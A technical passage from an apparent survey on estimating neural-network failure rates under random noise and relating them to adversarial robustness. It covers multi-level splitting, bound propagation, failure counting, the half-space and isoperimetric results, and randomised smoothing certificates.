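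Whether this is practical depends on the network. Webb and colleagues needed about three minutes for 10 billion draws with a tiny network, so 3 billion would take about one minute. With an image classifier of about two million parameters, 5 million draws took about an hour. At that speed, 3 billion draws would take about 25 days for a single image.

### Multi-level splitting

Webb and colleagues reduce the number of draws with adaptive multi-level splitting, which breaks one rare event into a series of more common ones. The method needs a score *s* that measures how close an input comes to a violation. For a classifier, *s* is the highest score of any wrong label minus the score of the original label, so the network fails when *s* is zero or more. The algorithm works as follows:

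1. Draw *N* inputs from the input model and compute *s* for each.
2. Set a level at the value of *s* that the top tenth of the inputs reach, or at zero if that value is positive. Record the fraction of inputs that reach the level.
3. If the level is zero, stop and multiply all the recorded fractions.
4. Otherwise, discard the inputs below the level and copy the remaining ones at random until there are *N* again.
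5. Move each copy through a series of small random steps. Reject any step that leaves the perturbation set or takes *s* below the level.
6. Return to step 2 with the new inputs.

Step 5 is a Markov chain, a random process in which the next position depends only on the current one. It spreads the identical copies over the region above the level, so they resemble fresh draws from that region. The rejection rule here is for a uniform input model. For other models, the Metropolis–Hastings algorithm also accounts for how probable the new input is.

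If the levels are *L*<sub>1</sub>, *L*<sub>2</sub> and so on up to *L*<sub>*K*</sub> = 0, and *L*<sub>0</sub> is minus infinity, the violation rate is a product of conditional probabilities:

$$\Pr\big(s(X)\ge 0\big)=\prod_{k=1}^{K}\Pr\big(s(X)\ge L_k \;\big|\; s(X)\ge L_{k-1}\big).$$

In the two-pixel example, *s* is 0.85 minus the sum of the two brightnesses. In the darkest tenth of the square, the sum is at most about 0.889, so the first level is about −0.039. Within this region, 31.25% of the images have a sum of 0.85 or less. Because this is more than a tenth, the second level is zero and the algorithm stops. The estimate is 0.1 × 0.3125 = 0.03125, which is the correct rate of 1 in 32.

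Estimating a failure rate of one in a billion takes about nine levels. With 10,000 inputs and 1,000 random steps per level, the network runs about 90 million times, compared with 100 billion for a plain estimate with 10% precision. Squaring the rate, to one in a billion billion, doubles the number of levels.

If the network has no failures, the level never reaches zero and the algorithm would run forever. Webb and colleagues therefore set a threshold for the running product. The product can only shrink, so the algorithm stops and returns zero once the product falls below the threshold.

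One test of multi-level splitting used a small network with six inputs that predicts whether two cars will collide. Formal verifiers had already shown that 172 of 500 properties of this network can be violated and the other 328 cannot. Multi-level splitting found a violation of all 172 and estimated a failure probability of zero for the other 328. Plain sampling missed 8 of the 172, even with 10 billion draws per property. Plain sampling took about three minutes per property, while splitting typically took about three seconds.

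The eight misses are consistent with the 3/*n* rule. After 10 billion draws without a failure, the rule gives an upper limit of 3 in 10 billion on the failure rate, and the rates for these properties may well be lower. If they are, all eight properties would rightly pass a target of one in a billion. Sampling would mislead only someone who took zero failures as proof that none exist.

Webb and colleagues also applied splitting to image classifiers, including the one with two million parameters. The estimates agreed with plain sampling wherever failures were common enough for a comparison. No comparison was possible for the rarest failures, so the main evidence for those estimates is that they stabilized as the Markov chains became longer. CIFAR-10 images, which have about four times as many inputs as MNIST digits, needed longer chains for similar accuracy.

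Splitting is more efficient, but its guarantee is weaker. The 3/*n* rule holds for any network, while splitting is reliable only if the chains explore the whole region above each level. If the failures lie in a small pocket and the scores do not rise near it, the surviving inputs may gather elsewhere, and the estimate will be too low. Webb and colleagues also found that keeping a larger share of the inputs at each level could bias the results, so they kept a tenth.

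### Bounds from inside the network

Sampling needs only the network's outputs, whereas *PROVEN* (Weng, Chen and colleagues, 2018) uses the network's internal structure to bound the violation rate without drawing samples. It starts from bound propagation, the technique that worst-case verifiers use. For an image *x*<sub>0</sub> and a radius ε, bound propagation produces a linear function *a*·*x* + *d* that is never greater than the margin, the amount by which the original label outscores a particular wrong one. Wherever this function is positive, the wrong label cannot outscore the original.

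Let μ be the value of the linear function at the clean image. The worst-case claim requires that

$$\mu-\epsilon\,\|a\|_1>0,$$

where ‖*a*‖<sub>1</sub> is the sum of the absolute weights. This condition allows every pixel to change by the full ε in the most harmful direction. Independent noise hardly ever does that, because many of the changes cancel out. If the noise in each pixel is independent, symmetric and at most ε, Hoeffding's inequality, a standard bound on sums of independent variables, gives

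$$\Pr(\text{the wrong label wins})\;\le\;\exp\!\Big(-\frac{\mu^2}{2\epsilon^2\|a\|_2^2}\Big),$$

where ‖*a*‖<sub>2</sub> is the square root of the sum of the squared weights.

To keep this probability below 1 in 10,000, μ must be at least 4.3 ε‖*a*‖<sub>2</sub>. If all 784 pixels of an MNIST digit had equal weights, ‖*a*‖<sub>1</sub> would be 28 times ‖*a*‖<sub>2</sub>. The function would then tolerate random noise about 6.5 times as large as the largest worst-case change it can withstand.

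Weng and colleagues measured much smaller gains. At a probability of 99.99%, the certified radius was up to 78.9% larger than the worst-case radius on small MNIST networks, but only 15.8% and 10.6% larger on two CIFAR-10 networks. These figures are averages over ten images.

The linear function is the main obstacle, because it has to hold throughout the ball and becomes less accurate as the ball grows. For one of the CIFAR-10 networks, the certified radius was 0.00264 at a probability of 99.99% and 0.00265 at 5%, so tolerating more failures barely increased the radius. If pixel values range from 0 to 1, both radii are smaller than one brightness step in an ordinary digital image.

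Hoeffding's inequality can be loose too. In the two-pixel example, it gives an upper bound of 57% on the violation rate, but the true rate is 3.1%. For inputs with so few dimensions, Weng and colleagues offer a way to calculate the distribution directly instead.

They also consider Gaussian noise and limit its standard deviation to a third of the radius. Any one pixel then stays within the radius 99.7% of the time. But if the noise is independent across pixels, all 784 pixels of a digit stay within it only about 12% of the time. The linear function is valid only inside the ball, so the Gaussian results are approximations, not strict guarantees.

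*BaB-prob* (2025) tightens bounds of this kind with branch and bound, splitting on ReLU units as worst-case verifiers do. The program adds up the cases to get lower and upper limits on the probability of a correct output. It then keeps splitting the case with the widest gap until both limits lie on the same side of the required probability. The probability of each case is easy to compute for Gaussian noise, but other distributions may require numerical integration or sampling, and sampling reintroduces some statistical error.

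Marzari, Cicalese and Farinelli (2025), in *Probabilistically Tightened Linear Relaxation-based Perturbation Analysis for Neural Network Verification*, combine bound propagation with sampling. They replace the guaranteed range of values for each unit, which is often much wider than necessary, with the range between the smallest and largest values in a random sample. To choose the sample size, they start from a result by the statistician Samuel Wilks:

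$$n \;\ge\; \frac{\ln(1-\psi)}{\ln R}.$$

With confidence ψ, at least a share *R* of the perturbation set then stays within the sampled limit. For ψ = 95% and *R* = 1 − *p*, the formula reduces to the 3/*n* rule. This guarantee bounds the share of inputs that can exceed the limit but not how far they can exceed it, so the method also uses extreme value theory, the statistics of largest and smallest values, to bound the excess.

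The narrower ranges made it possible to certify radii up to 3.31 times as large as earlier probabilistic methods could. They also made it possible to answer, with at least 99% confidence, some competition tasks that formal verifiers had left undecided. But an attacker can search for inputs that push a unit outside its sampled range, and a random sample is unlikely to contain them.

### Counting the failures

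Exact counting avoids statistical error but is extremely slow. Marzari and colleagues proved that the problem is #P-complete, so it is at least as hard as counting all the solutions of a logic puzzle, whereas ordinary verification only has to find one. Their exact counter took more than three hours on small networks with two inputs. With five inputs, it had not finished after 24 hours.

They therefore developed an approximate method, CountingProVe, which also produced the ACAS Xu ranges. It repeatedly splits the input region in two, with about half of the sampled violations in each part, and keeps one part at random. When the remaining part is small enough, it counts the violations there exactly and scales the result up to the whole region. It also multiplies each estimate by a factor slightly below one.

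A single estimate may be too high with probability up to 98.6%. The method therefore repeats the procedure 350 times and keeps the lowest estimate, which is too high only if all 350 are. The probability of that is below 1%, so the lowest estimate serves as a lower limit on the violation rate. Counting the safe inputs in the same way gives the upper limit.

The ranges for ACAS Xu took about four hours per network to compute and were between 2.4 and 4.6 percentage points wide. Plain sampling seems better for failures this common. If about 3% of inputs fail, 1,000 random draws and an exact binomial calculation give a range about three points wide with the same 99% confidence, and a network this small can process 1,000 inputs almost instantly.

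Approximate counting has a clearer advantage when violations are rare. Baluta and colleagues translate a network and a property into a logical formula, then use random hashing to divide the formula's solutions into many small groups. A solver counts the solutions in one group, and the program multiplies that count by the number of groups. The estimate is within a chosen factor of the true count, with a chosen level of confidence, however small the true count is. Baluta and colleagues show that no sampling method can use a manageable number of draws and guarantee this for every network, unless certain problems that most computer scientists consider hard are easy.

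Their tool works on binarized networks, whose weights are all +1 or −1. They applied it to 84 such networks with 6,280 to 51,410 parameters, and it solved 97.1% of 1,056 counting problems within 24 hours each. The counts also let them compare networks that all have some failures. Networks with either of two defences meant to improve robustness had more misclassified inputs near the test images than networks without the defence.

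These counts give failure probabilities only if all inputs are equally likely. In the two-pixel example, the failure rate is 3.1% under uniform noise. If the noise is Gaussian with a standard deviation of 0.03 per pixel, most images stay near the centre and the network fails only about once in 5,000 draws. Baluta and colleagues suggest weighting inputs to represent other distributions, but leave this to future work. PROVEN and multi-level splitting can already use some non-uniform distributions, but someone still has to choose the right one.

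### Choosing an estimator

Zhao's guide lists 15 papers on estimators and related measures, nearly all about image classification. Several improve on the work of Webb and colleagues, who suggested that the random steps in splitting could follow the network's gradients, the directions in which its scores change fastest. Zhao reports that in 2023 Tit, Furon and Rousset built an efficient estimator that uses gradients this way.

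When Zhao wrote, no benchmark compared the estimators with one another. Zhang and colleagues have since published a benchmark for probabilistic robustness with 229 networks, but it compares training methods, not methods of estimating failure rates. It is therefore hard to know which estimator to trust when two disagree about a very small rate.

In other recent work, Mu and Lim combine their tests of individual images into upper and lower bounds on the mean probabilistic robustness across a whole data distribution. Wang and colleagues aim for cautious estimates when the noise distribution is unknown.

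Levene and Harris (2026), in *Robustness of neural networks to random noise perturbations of their inputs*, measure robustness by the mean squared error, the average squared difference between the network's output and the correct value. Their method treats the network as a black box and quickly calculates a likely upper limit on this error for a given amount of noise. However, the average can stay low even if a few outputs are badly wrong. The mean squared error therefore does not replace a violation rate when rare failures are dangerous.

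### When the estimate is zero

In their experiment with certified training, Webb and colleagues set the stopping threshold at exp(−250), or about 10<sup>−109</sup>. For 50 test digits, they compared the share with an estimated failure rate below this threshold to the share certified as robust. The true share of digits without any failures should lie between the two, because the certification method can reject a robust digit and a digit with a failure rate below the threshold can still have failures.

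For random noise, a failure rate below 10<sup>−109</sup> is effectively zero. A camera that had taken a billion images per second since the Big Bang would almost certainly never have captured one that caused such a failure. But the result is not a proof, because the estimate could be too low if the Markov chains missed a region of failures, and even a correct estimate leaves room for an enormous number of failures.

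An MNIST digit has 784 pixels, and a change of up to 0.1 allows each pixel at least 26 values in an ordinary digital image. The perturbation set therefore contains more than 10<sup>1,100</sup> images. An attacker needs only one misclassified image, and if a fraction of exp(−250) of the set were misclassified, there would be more than 10<sup>1,000</sup> of them.

Webb and colleagues acknowledge this limitation, writing that the distance to the closest failure may matter more than how common failures are if there is an explicit and effective adversary. Their method may also miss failures whose total probability is below the threshold or exactly zero. They still recommend it where failures arise by chance, where a network without any failures is unrealistic, or where the network is too large to verify.

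Only the condition that failures arise by chance concerns the threat. The other two are reasons a certificate may be unavailable, but they do not make a low failure rate more useful against an attacker. A manufacturer that faces attackers and cannot verify its network still lacks evidence that the network will withstand them.

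## What a low failure rate implies about the nearest failure

A low failure rate does not guarantee that the nearest failure is far away, so sampling cannot replace verification. For one simple shape of error set, the rate determines the distance exactly. Trained networks often behave roughly as if their error sets had this shape, but not always, and an attacker can exploit the exceptions.

### The half-space formula

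Suppose the boundary between right and wrong labels is flat, like a line in two dimensions or a plane in three. The error set is then a *half-space*, everything on the far side of the boundary. Let *d* be the straight-line distance from the clean image to the boundary, and let *w* be the unit vector pointing from the image to the nearest point on the boundary. A perturbation δ causes a failure exactly when it moves the image at least *d* in the direction of *w*, which means *w*·δ ≥ *d*.

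Now let δ be Gaussian noise, independent in each pixel, with standard deviation σ. The quantity *w*·δ is a weighted sum of these independent values. Because the squared weights add up to 1, the sum is also Gaussian with standard deviation σ, however many pixels the image has. The failure rate μ is therefore

$$\mu=\Pr(w\cdot\delta\ge d)=\Phi\!\left(-\frac{d}{\sigma}\right),\qquad\text{so}\qquad d=-\sigma\,\Phi^{-1}(\mu).$$

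Here Φ(*t*) is the probability that a normal variable with mean 0 and standard deviation 1 is at most *t*, and Φ<sup>−1</sup> is its inverse. When the failure rate μ is below one half, Φ<sup>−1</sup>(μ) is negative, so the distance is positive.

The two-pixel classifier has a flat boundary. The clean image's pixel brightnesses sum to 1 and the threshold is 0.85, so the boundary is 0.15/√2, or about 0.106, from the image. With σ = 0.03, this is about 3.54 standard deviations, which gives the failure rate of roughly 1 in 5,000 mentioned earlier. Someone who knew that the boundary was flat could calculate the distance from σ and the failure rate, without looking inside the network.

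Ford, Gilmer and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial Examples Are a Natural Consequence of Test Error in Noise*, apply the formula to images with 3,072 inputs, the size of a CIFAR-10 photograph (32 by 32 pixels with three colour values each). If a classifier with a flat boundary fails on 1% of noisy copies at σ = 0.1, then Φ<sup>−1</sup>(0.01) is about −2.33 and the nearest failure is 0.23 away. The squared length of the noise is a sum of 3,072 squares that average σ² each, so a typical draw has length σ√3072, or about 5.54. A change chosen to reach the nearest failure can therefore be about 24 times shorter than typical noise, which causes a failure only 1% of the time.

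In three dimensions, typical noise at the same σ would be only 0.17 long, less than the distance to the boundary. The large gap appears only in high dimensions, where almost all of the noise runs parallel to the boundary and has no effect. The part towards the boundary stays at about 0.1, while the total length grows with the square root of the number of inputs.

Lower failure rates push the boundary outwards very slowly:

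| Failure rate at σ = 0.1 | Distance to the nearest failure | Typical noise length divided by this distance |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 0.23 | 24 |
| 10<sup>−6</sup> | 0.48 | 12 |
| 10<sup>−9</sup> | 0.60 | 9 |
| about 10<sup>−669</sup> | 5.54 | 1 |

A network that fails once in a billion draws would meet many safety targets, but its nearest failure is less than three times as far away as that of a network that fails once in a hundred. To withstand every change as large as typical noise, the classifier would need a failure rate of about 10<sup>−669</sup>. Showing this by plain sampling would take more than 10<sup>669</sup> draws, by the 3/*n* rule.

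Robustness to heavier noise implies a larger distance to the nearest failure, but the network then has to recognise images that the noise has largely obscured. Ford and colleagues calculate that even at σ = 0.6, the failure rate must be below 10<sup>−15</sup> for the nearest failure to be more than 5.0 away.

### What holds for every error set

Real boundaries are not flat. The Gaussian isoperimetric inequality, a theorem from the 1970s, requires no assumption about the boundary or the network. Let *X* be a noisy copy of the clean image, with Gaussian noise of standard deviation σ in each pixel, and let μ be the probability that *X* lies in the error set *E*. Then for every distance *r* ≥ 0,

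$$\Pr\big(\mathrm{distance}(X,E)\le r\big)\;\ge\;\Phi\!\left(\Phi^{-1}(\mu)+\frac{r}{\sigma}\right).$$

The left side is the share of noisy images that have a failure within distance *r*. The two sides are equal when *E* is a half-space, so among error sets with the same failure rate, a half-space keeps noisy images as far from failures as possible.

If μ is below one half, setting the right side to one half shows that the median distance from a noisy image to the nearest failure is at most −σΦ<sup>−1</sup>(μ), the same expression as before. In the example with 1% failures, at least half of all noisy images are within 0.23 of a failure and at least 99% are within 0.47, whatever the shape of the error set.

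The isoperimetric inequality limits the distance from a typical noisy image to the nearest error, but in 3,072 dimensions the noisy images are about 5.54 away from the clean one. The distance from the clean image to its nearest error depends on the shape of the error set. Suppose a classifier is right on every image within 5.71 of the clean image and wrong on everything beyond. The length of the noise has a standard deviation of about 0.07, so only about 1% of draws are longer than 5.71. This classifier has the same failure rate as the one with the flat boundary, but its nearest failure is almost 25 times as far from the clean image. The isoperimetric inequality still holds, because a typical noisy image is only about 0.17 from the edge. A failure rate of 1% therefore proves that an attacker who starts from a noisy image usually needs only a tiny change, but it proves the same for the clean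 image only if the boundary is flat or nearly so.

### How closely trained networks follow the formula

Ford and colleagues tested whether the formula still predicts the distance from clean images to the nearest failure, using networks on CIFAR-10 and on ImageNet, a large collection of photographs in 1,000 classes. For each image, they found the noise level at which 1% of noisy copies failed. They then searched for the nearest failure with PGD and compared its distance with the formula's prediction. They plotted medians for groups of 50 images, and most were close to the prediction. A CIFAR-10 network trained on adversarial examples deviated the most, with failures farther away than predicted.

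Ford and colleagues conclude that adversarial examples are about as close as one should expect from the errors that networks make in noise, and that explaining them doesn't require any strange property of the boundary. Their measurements support this for typical images, but PGD may miss the nearest failure, so the true distances can be shorter than the plotted ones. A median over 50 images also gives little information about any single image.

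One of their examples shows how far a single image can depart from the prediction. The model labeled 0.1% of noisy copies of an ImageNet panda photograph "miniature poodle" at σ = 0.08. The formula predicts a poodle error at a distance of 0.246, and an attack aimed at that label found one at 0.189. But an attack that accepted any wrong label found an error at 0.024, about a tenth of the predicted distance. This comparison is not quite fair, because the 0.1% counts only copies labeled as poodles, but the formula would give 0.024 only if about 38% of the noisy copies received some wrong label.

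In the other example, from CIFAR-10, the attack found an error at 0.159, twice the 0.081 that Ford and colleagues give as the prediction. (Their stated failure rate of 0.21% would actually give about 0.11.)

They also tested the isoperimetric inequality, which concerns distances from noisy images. For each test image, they drew 1,000 noisy copies, ran PGD from each one and took the median distance to a failure. In all five networks, the medians were close to the largest value that the inequality allows. Training on adversarial examples increased these distances mainly by reducing the failure rate in noise. Little other improvement was possible because the networks were already near the limit.

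Ford and colleagues found one clear exception, an MNIST network trained on adversarial examples. It withstands small changes to every pixel, but its accuracy in Gaussian noise with σ = 0.3 is 78.2%, compared with 96.9% for an ordinary network. The network seems to have learned to round each pixel to black or white. If the cutoff is 0.5, an attacker can change every black pixel by 0.3 without any effect. But Gaussian noise with σ = 0.3 exceeds 0.5 in about 5% of pixels, which would turn dozens of black pixels white. The boundary of such a network is nothing like a plane, so its failure rate in noise is a poor guide to the distance to the nearest error.

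### Random directions and small attacks

In *Robustness of classifiers*, Fawzi, Moosavi-Dezfooli and Frossard (2016) asked how far an image has to move in a random direction before its label changes. If a flat boundary is at distance *r* and the image moves along a random direction *v* of length 1, it reaches the boundary after travelling *r*/|*w*·*v*|, moving backwards along *v* if necessary. In *n* dimensions, |*w*·*v*| is typically about 1/√*n*, so the image has to travel about √*n* times as far as in the worst direction. This is about 55 times as far for CIFAR-10 and about 390 times as far for standard ImageNet inputs. The factor of 24 in the earlier example is smaller because it applies to the most harmful 1% of noise draws, which move at least 2.33 times as far towards the boundary as a typical draw.

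Fawzi and colleagues prove a similar result for curved boundaries, up to constant factors, as long as the curvature is small enough. They also consider an attacker who receives *m* random patterns and may add them to the image in any proportions. The best combination reaches the boundary after about √(*n*/*m*) times the shortest distance. High dimensions therefore give much less protection against an attacker with a little control than against random noise. With only 1% of the possible directions, the attacker needs a change about ten times as large as the smallest one that works, which may still be hard to see.

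They checked this prediction on four image classifiers, with 1,000 images for each. When *m* was between a hundredth and a quarter of the number of dimensions, the measured distances were on average 0% to 10% larger than predicted. These averages support the formula for partly random attacks. They are weaker evidence that it holds for a single random direction, because the image then has to move much farther and the boundary has to be flat over a much larger region.

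Sampling becomes even less informative if the total length of the noise stays fixed as the number of dimensions grows. Sutton, Zhou and colleagues (2023), in *How Adversarial Attacks Can Disrupt Seemingly Stable Accurate Classifiers*, consider noise drawn uniformly from a round ball of radius ρ, with a flat boundary at distance *r* from the centre. They prove that the failure rate is at most

$$\frac12\left(1-\frac{r^2}{\rho^2}\right)^{n/2}.$$

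With 3,072 inputs, this limit is about 3 × 10<sup>−28</sup> if the noise is up to five times as long as the shortest attack, and about 10<sup>−7</sup> if it is up to ten times as long.

The rate falls exponentially with *n* here, but not in the example of Ford and colleagues, which fixes the noise per pixel, so the total length grows as σ√*n*. If ρ is σ√*n*, the limit approaches ½ exp(−*r*²/2σ²), which does not depend on *n*. A claim that high dimensions make failures rare is therefore incomplete unless it specifies which measure of noise is held fixed.

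Sutton and colleagues also ran experiments. They trained networks to tell two CIFAR-10 classes apart and attacked each image. The attack succeeded on about 90% of test images. For each of these, they drew 2,000 random perturbations of up to a chosen multiple of the attack's length and recorded whether any caused a failure. The figures are medians over several pairs of classes:

| Largest noise length, relative to the attack | Attackable images with at least one failure in 2,000 draws |
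|---|---|
| 2 times | 0.17% |
| 5 times | 2.57% |
| 10 times | 40.57% |

On two standard ImageNet classifiers, attacks succeeded on 94% and 97% of images. Noise up to ten times as long as the attack perturbations caused a failure in only 2.5% and 1.4% of the attackable images.

These results confirm that a network can withstand large random changes and still fail under a small chosen one. But the CIFAR-10 networks failed far more often in noise than the theorem allows for a flat boundary at the attack's distance. With noise ten times as long as the attack's change, the theorem would allow failures in at most 0.02% of images, but 41% failed. One possible explanation is that the attack moved each image in only one direction, so the nearest failure may have been much closer than the one it found. Boundaries that curve around the image would also make failures in noise more common.

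The theory also suggests why accurate networks are hard to test with noise. Sutton and colleagues construct an example in which the typical distance to the boundary shrinks to zero as the number of dimensions grows. In that case, random perturbations cause failures at a steady rate in any number of dimensions. If there is a small but fixed gap between the data and the boundary, the rate instead falls to zero as the number of dimensions grows. The gap protects against attacks shorter than itself, but it also makes the failures just beyond it hard to find with random noise of a fixed length.

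### Why a negligible rate does not exclude a nearby failure

Apart from the exact formula for flat boundaries, these results give only an upper limit on the distance to the nearest failure when the failure rate is known. A developer needs a lower limit to replace a certificate. No such limit exists without an assumption about the shape of the error set, because a region in a high-dimensional space can be wide in every direction and still have almost no volume.

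Suppose the perturbation set is a round ball with 3,072 dimensions, and the network fails everywhere in a smaller ball of half the radius inside it. Volume is proportional to the radius raised to the power of the dimension, so the share of the perturbation set that fails is

$$\left(\tfrac12\right)^{3072}\approx 10^{-925}.$$

A ball with half the allowed radius fits between the clean image and the edge of the perturbation set, touching both. If the network fails throughout this ball, it has failures arbitrarily close to the clean image. An attacker doesn't have to aim precisely, because an attack aimed at the ball's centre still works if it misses by up to half the allowed radius. Uniform random draws would never find this region in practice, and multi-level splitting would not report it with the stopping threshold of about 10<sup>−109</sup> that Webb and colleagues used. The same calculation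 applies to a cube with sides half as long as those of a cubic perturbation set, so it does not depend on the choice of norm.

Tests with Gaussian noise can also miss failures close to the original image. At σ = 0.1 and with 3,072 inputs, nearly every draw has a length between 5.3 and 5.8, and the probability of a length below 1 is less than 10<sup>−1,600</sup>. A network could misclassify every altered image within a distance of 1 of the original, and tests at this noise level would not reveal it. Tests with weaker noise would expose that large region of failures, but not a small ball of failures off to one side.

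These error sets are artificial, but Gilmer, Metz and colleagues (2018), in *The Relationship Between High-Dimensional Geometry and Adversarial Examples*, found similar behaviour in networks that they trained in the ordinary way. The networks had to tell apart two concentric spheres in 500 dimensions, with radii 1 and 1.3. The random inputs came from the spheres themselves, not from noise around one clean input. After training on 50 million points, a ReLU network made no errors on 20 million new ones, but a search restricted to the inner sphere found errors at an average distance of 0.18 from random starting points. For comparison, the closest two of 10,000 random points on that sphere were 1.25 apart.

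A simpler network shows how this can happen. In suitable coordinates *z*<sub>1</sub>, …, *z*<sub>500</sub>, it assigns a point to the outer sphere when

$$\sum_{i=1}^{500}\alpha_i z_i^2>1,$$

where training determines the weights α<sub>*i*</sub>. The network is perfect exactly when every weight lies between 1/1.3², or about 0.59, and 1. If a single weight is above 1, the point on the inner sphere along that axis gets the wrong label. A random point spreads its length over all 500 axes, however, so the sum depends mainly on the average weight, and the errors in individual weights cancel out. When Gilmer, Metz and colleagues trained this network on a million points, 325 of the 500 weights ended up outside the correct range. The network still made no mistakes on 20 million test points, and a normal approximation puts its error rate at about 10<sup>−20</sup>. Approximations are unreliable so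 far into the tail, but the wrong weights prove that failures exist.

With 50 million training points, the same simple network learned a perfect solution, so nearby failures were avoidable in this task. The test results could not distinguish the perfect network from the flawed one.

In some tasks, adversarial examples are unavoidable. *Classifier-independent Lower-Bounds for Adversarial Robustness* (Dohmatob, 2020) derives limits on robustness that apply to every classifier, including those that make no errors on ordinary inputs. For example, suppose one class consists of a pixel with brightness 0.45 and the other of a pixel with brightness 0.55. A classifier can label both correctly. But if an attacker may change the brightness by 0.05, both can become 0.5, and whichever label the classifier gives to 0.5 is wrong for one of them. The attacker's success depends on how close the classes are,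 which ordinary test error does not measure.

### Randomised smoothing

A low failure rate in noise can nevertheless lead to a valid worst-case guarantee, if the developer changes the classifier. In randomised smoothing, the developer starts with any base classifier *f* and defines a smoothed classifier *g*, which returns the label that *f* gives most often to noisy copies of the input:

$$g(x)=\arg\max_c\;\Pr\big(f(x+\varepsilon)=c\big),\qquad \varepsilon\sim\mathcal N(0,\sigma^2 I).$$

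Randomized smoothing classifies many noisy copies of an input and takes the majority answer. A small failing region can't decide the outcome, because it affects only the few copies that land in it. Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter (2019), in *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing*, proved exactly how far an attacker has to move the input to change the majority.

Suppose *f* gives label A to a share *p* of the noisy copies of *x*, with *p* above one half. An attacker adds a perturbation δ, which shifts the whole cloud of noisy copies. The proof finds the smallest share of label A that could remain:

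1. Imagine that an opponent may design *f*, provided that it still gives label A with probability *p* around *x*. The opponent can therefore place wrong labels on a region with probability 1 − *p*.
2. The opponent wants this region to have the highest possible probability after the shift. The best points for this purpose are those whose probability density increases by the largest factor.
3. For Gaussian noise, this factor depends only on how far a point lies in the direction of δ, and it grows with that distance. The opponent should therefore place all the wrong labels beyond a flat boundary perpendicular to δ.
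4. To contain probability 1 − *p* around *x*, this half-space must begin at a distance of σΦ<sup>−1</sup>(*p*) from *x*.
5. The shift moves the centre of the cloud towards the boundary by ‖δ‖, the length of the perturbation. Label A keeps a share of Φ(Φ<sup>−1</sup>(*p*) − ‖δ‖/σ).

This share stays above one half exactly when

$$\|\delta\|<R=\sigma\,\Phi^{-1}(p).$$

Every perturbation shorter than *R* therefore leaves the smoothed classifier's label unchanged. If the developer also knows that the second most common label has a share of at most *q*, the radius becomes (σ/2)(Φ<sup>−1</sup>(*p*) − Φ<sup>−1</sup>(*q*)), which reduces to the simpler formula when *q* = 1 − *p*. Cohen and colleagues also prove that nobody can certify a larger radius from these shares alone, because the base classifier could be the opponent's half-space.

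With μ = 1 − *p*, this is the half-space formula again, but it now requires no assumption about the shape of the error set. A base classifier that correctly labels 99% of noisy copies at σ = 0.1 yields a certified radius of 0.23. If the boundary is flat, this radius is the distance to the base classifier's nearest failure. Otherwise, it is a guaranteed minimum distance to the smoothed classifier's nearest failure and implies nothing about the base classifier.

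The two-pixel classifier has a flat boundary, so smoothing changes none of its labels and the certified radius equals the true distance, 0.106. Smoothing does change labels when a network misclassifies the images in a small ball close to the clean image. An attacker who moves the image into that ball fools the base classifier, but the smoothed classifier still labels the image correctly because it takes a majority vote over noisy copies, most of which fall outside the ball. A company that certifies the smoothed classifier but installs the base classifier to save time therefore has no guarantee for the classifier it uses.

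### Sampling limits on the certified radius

For a neural network, nobody can calculate *p* exactly. Cohen and colleagues run the base classifier on *n* noisy copies and compute a lower confidence limit for *p*. In the best case, all *n* copies receive the same label. The limit is then α<sup>1/*n*</sup>, where α is the accepted probability of a false certificate, so the radius cannot exceed

$$R_{\max}=\sigma\,\Phi^{-1}\big(\alpha^{1/n}\big).$$

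This bound uses the same calculation as the 3/*n* rule, with a stricter confidence level. For α = 0.001, zero failures in *n* draws imply a failure rate of at most about 6.9/*n*.

| Noisy copies, all with the same label | Largest certifiable radius |
|---|---|
| 1,000 | 2.46σ |
| 10,000 | 3.20σ |
| 100,000 | 3.81σ |
| 1,000,000 | 4.35σ |
| 1,000,000,000 | 5.68σ |

Going from 100,000 noisy copies of an image to a billion increases the certified radius by only about half. Extending the radius by raising σ takes less computation, but the base classifier then has to recognise noisier images, so it labels fewer of them correctly. Cohen and colleagues note that high-resolution images lose less of their content at a given σ, which allows a larger σ to be used.

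Sutton and colleagues object that methods based on random noise may need a number of samples that grows exponentially with the dimension, because so few perturbations cause a failure. This is a fair objection to using noise to find the base classifier's failures, but smoothing only requires evidence that most noisy copies receive the same label. The number of copies required depends on *R*/σ, not directly on the dimension. It still grows roughly exponentially with the square of *R*/σ, which is why the table flattens out so quickly.

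The smoothed classifier also has to classify many noisy copies of each input and take a majority vote. With 100 copies, Cohen and colleagues needed 0.15 seconds per ImageNet prediction. Their procedure abstains if the vote is too close, which happened on 12% of ordinary images with 100 copies and 1% with 10,000. An attacker within the certified radius cannot change the majority of the ideal smoothed classifier, but can bring the vote close to a tie and make the procedure abstain very often. For a system that must always give an answer, such as a car's object detector, a forced abstention may be a failure.

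### Current results for smoothed classifiers

The usual score is certified accuracy, the share of test images that the smoothed classifier labels correctly with at least a given certified radius. In 2019, Cohen and colleagues reached 49% on ImageNet at an L2 radius of 0.5, and 12% at a radius of 3.0. Within an L2 radius of 1.0, an attacker could change one colour value by the full brightness range, or 1,000 values by 8 steps out of 255 each. But a change of length 0.5 spread evenly over the roughly 150,000 values of an ImageNet input alters each value by only a third of a brightness step. Smoothing therefore protects better against attacks with a small total size than against attacks that change every pixel by a fixed amount.

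Newer systems use a diffusion model, a network trained to turn noise into images, to remove the noise from each copy before an ordinary classifier labels it. The guarantee still holds because the proof allows any base classifier, including a diffusion model combined with a classifier. Developers can therefore use strong existing networks, such as the one in *Adaptive Diffusion Denoised Smoothing* (2025), which correctly labels 88.6% of ImageNet test images when there is no noise.

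Cleaning introduces errors, since the diffusion model never estimates the noise perfectly and the cleaned images differ from those the classifier was trained on. In *Robustifying Diffusion-Denoised Smoothing Against Covariate Shift*, Hedayatnia, Tavassolipour and colleagues (2025) search for noise that makes these errors as harmful as possible and train the classifier on the resulting images. Their method set new records for certified L2 accuracy on MNIST, CIFAR-10 and ImageNet.

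Other recent work aims to reduce the computing time that sampling requires. *RRISE* (2026) reports that certifying the 50,000 images of the ImageNet test set with Cohen and colleagues' method, using 100,000 copies per image, takes over 1,500 hours on a graphics processor.

*Laplace-Bridged Randomized Smoothing for Fast Certified Robustness* (2026) makes certification almost ten times faster by calculating the effect of the noise on a local linear approximation of the network. It also reports higher certified accuracy on CIFAR-10 for the L1 norm, which adds up the absolute changes to all pixel values. Its accuracy is 84.3% at an L1 radius of 0.5 and 76.1% at a radius of 3.0, compared with 69.8% and 29.2% for the best earlier method in the comparison. A radius calculated this way is only as reliable as the linear approximation, whereas the proof by Cohen and colleagues needs no assumption about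 the network.

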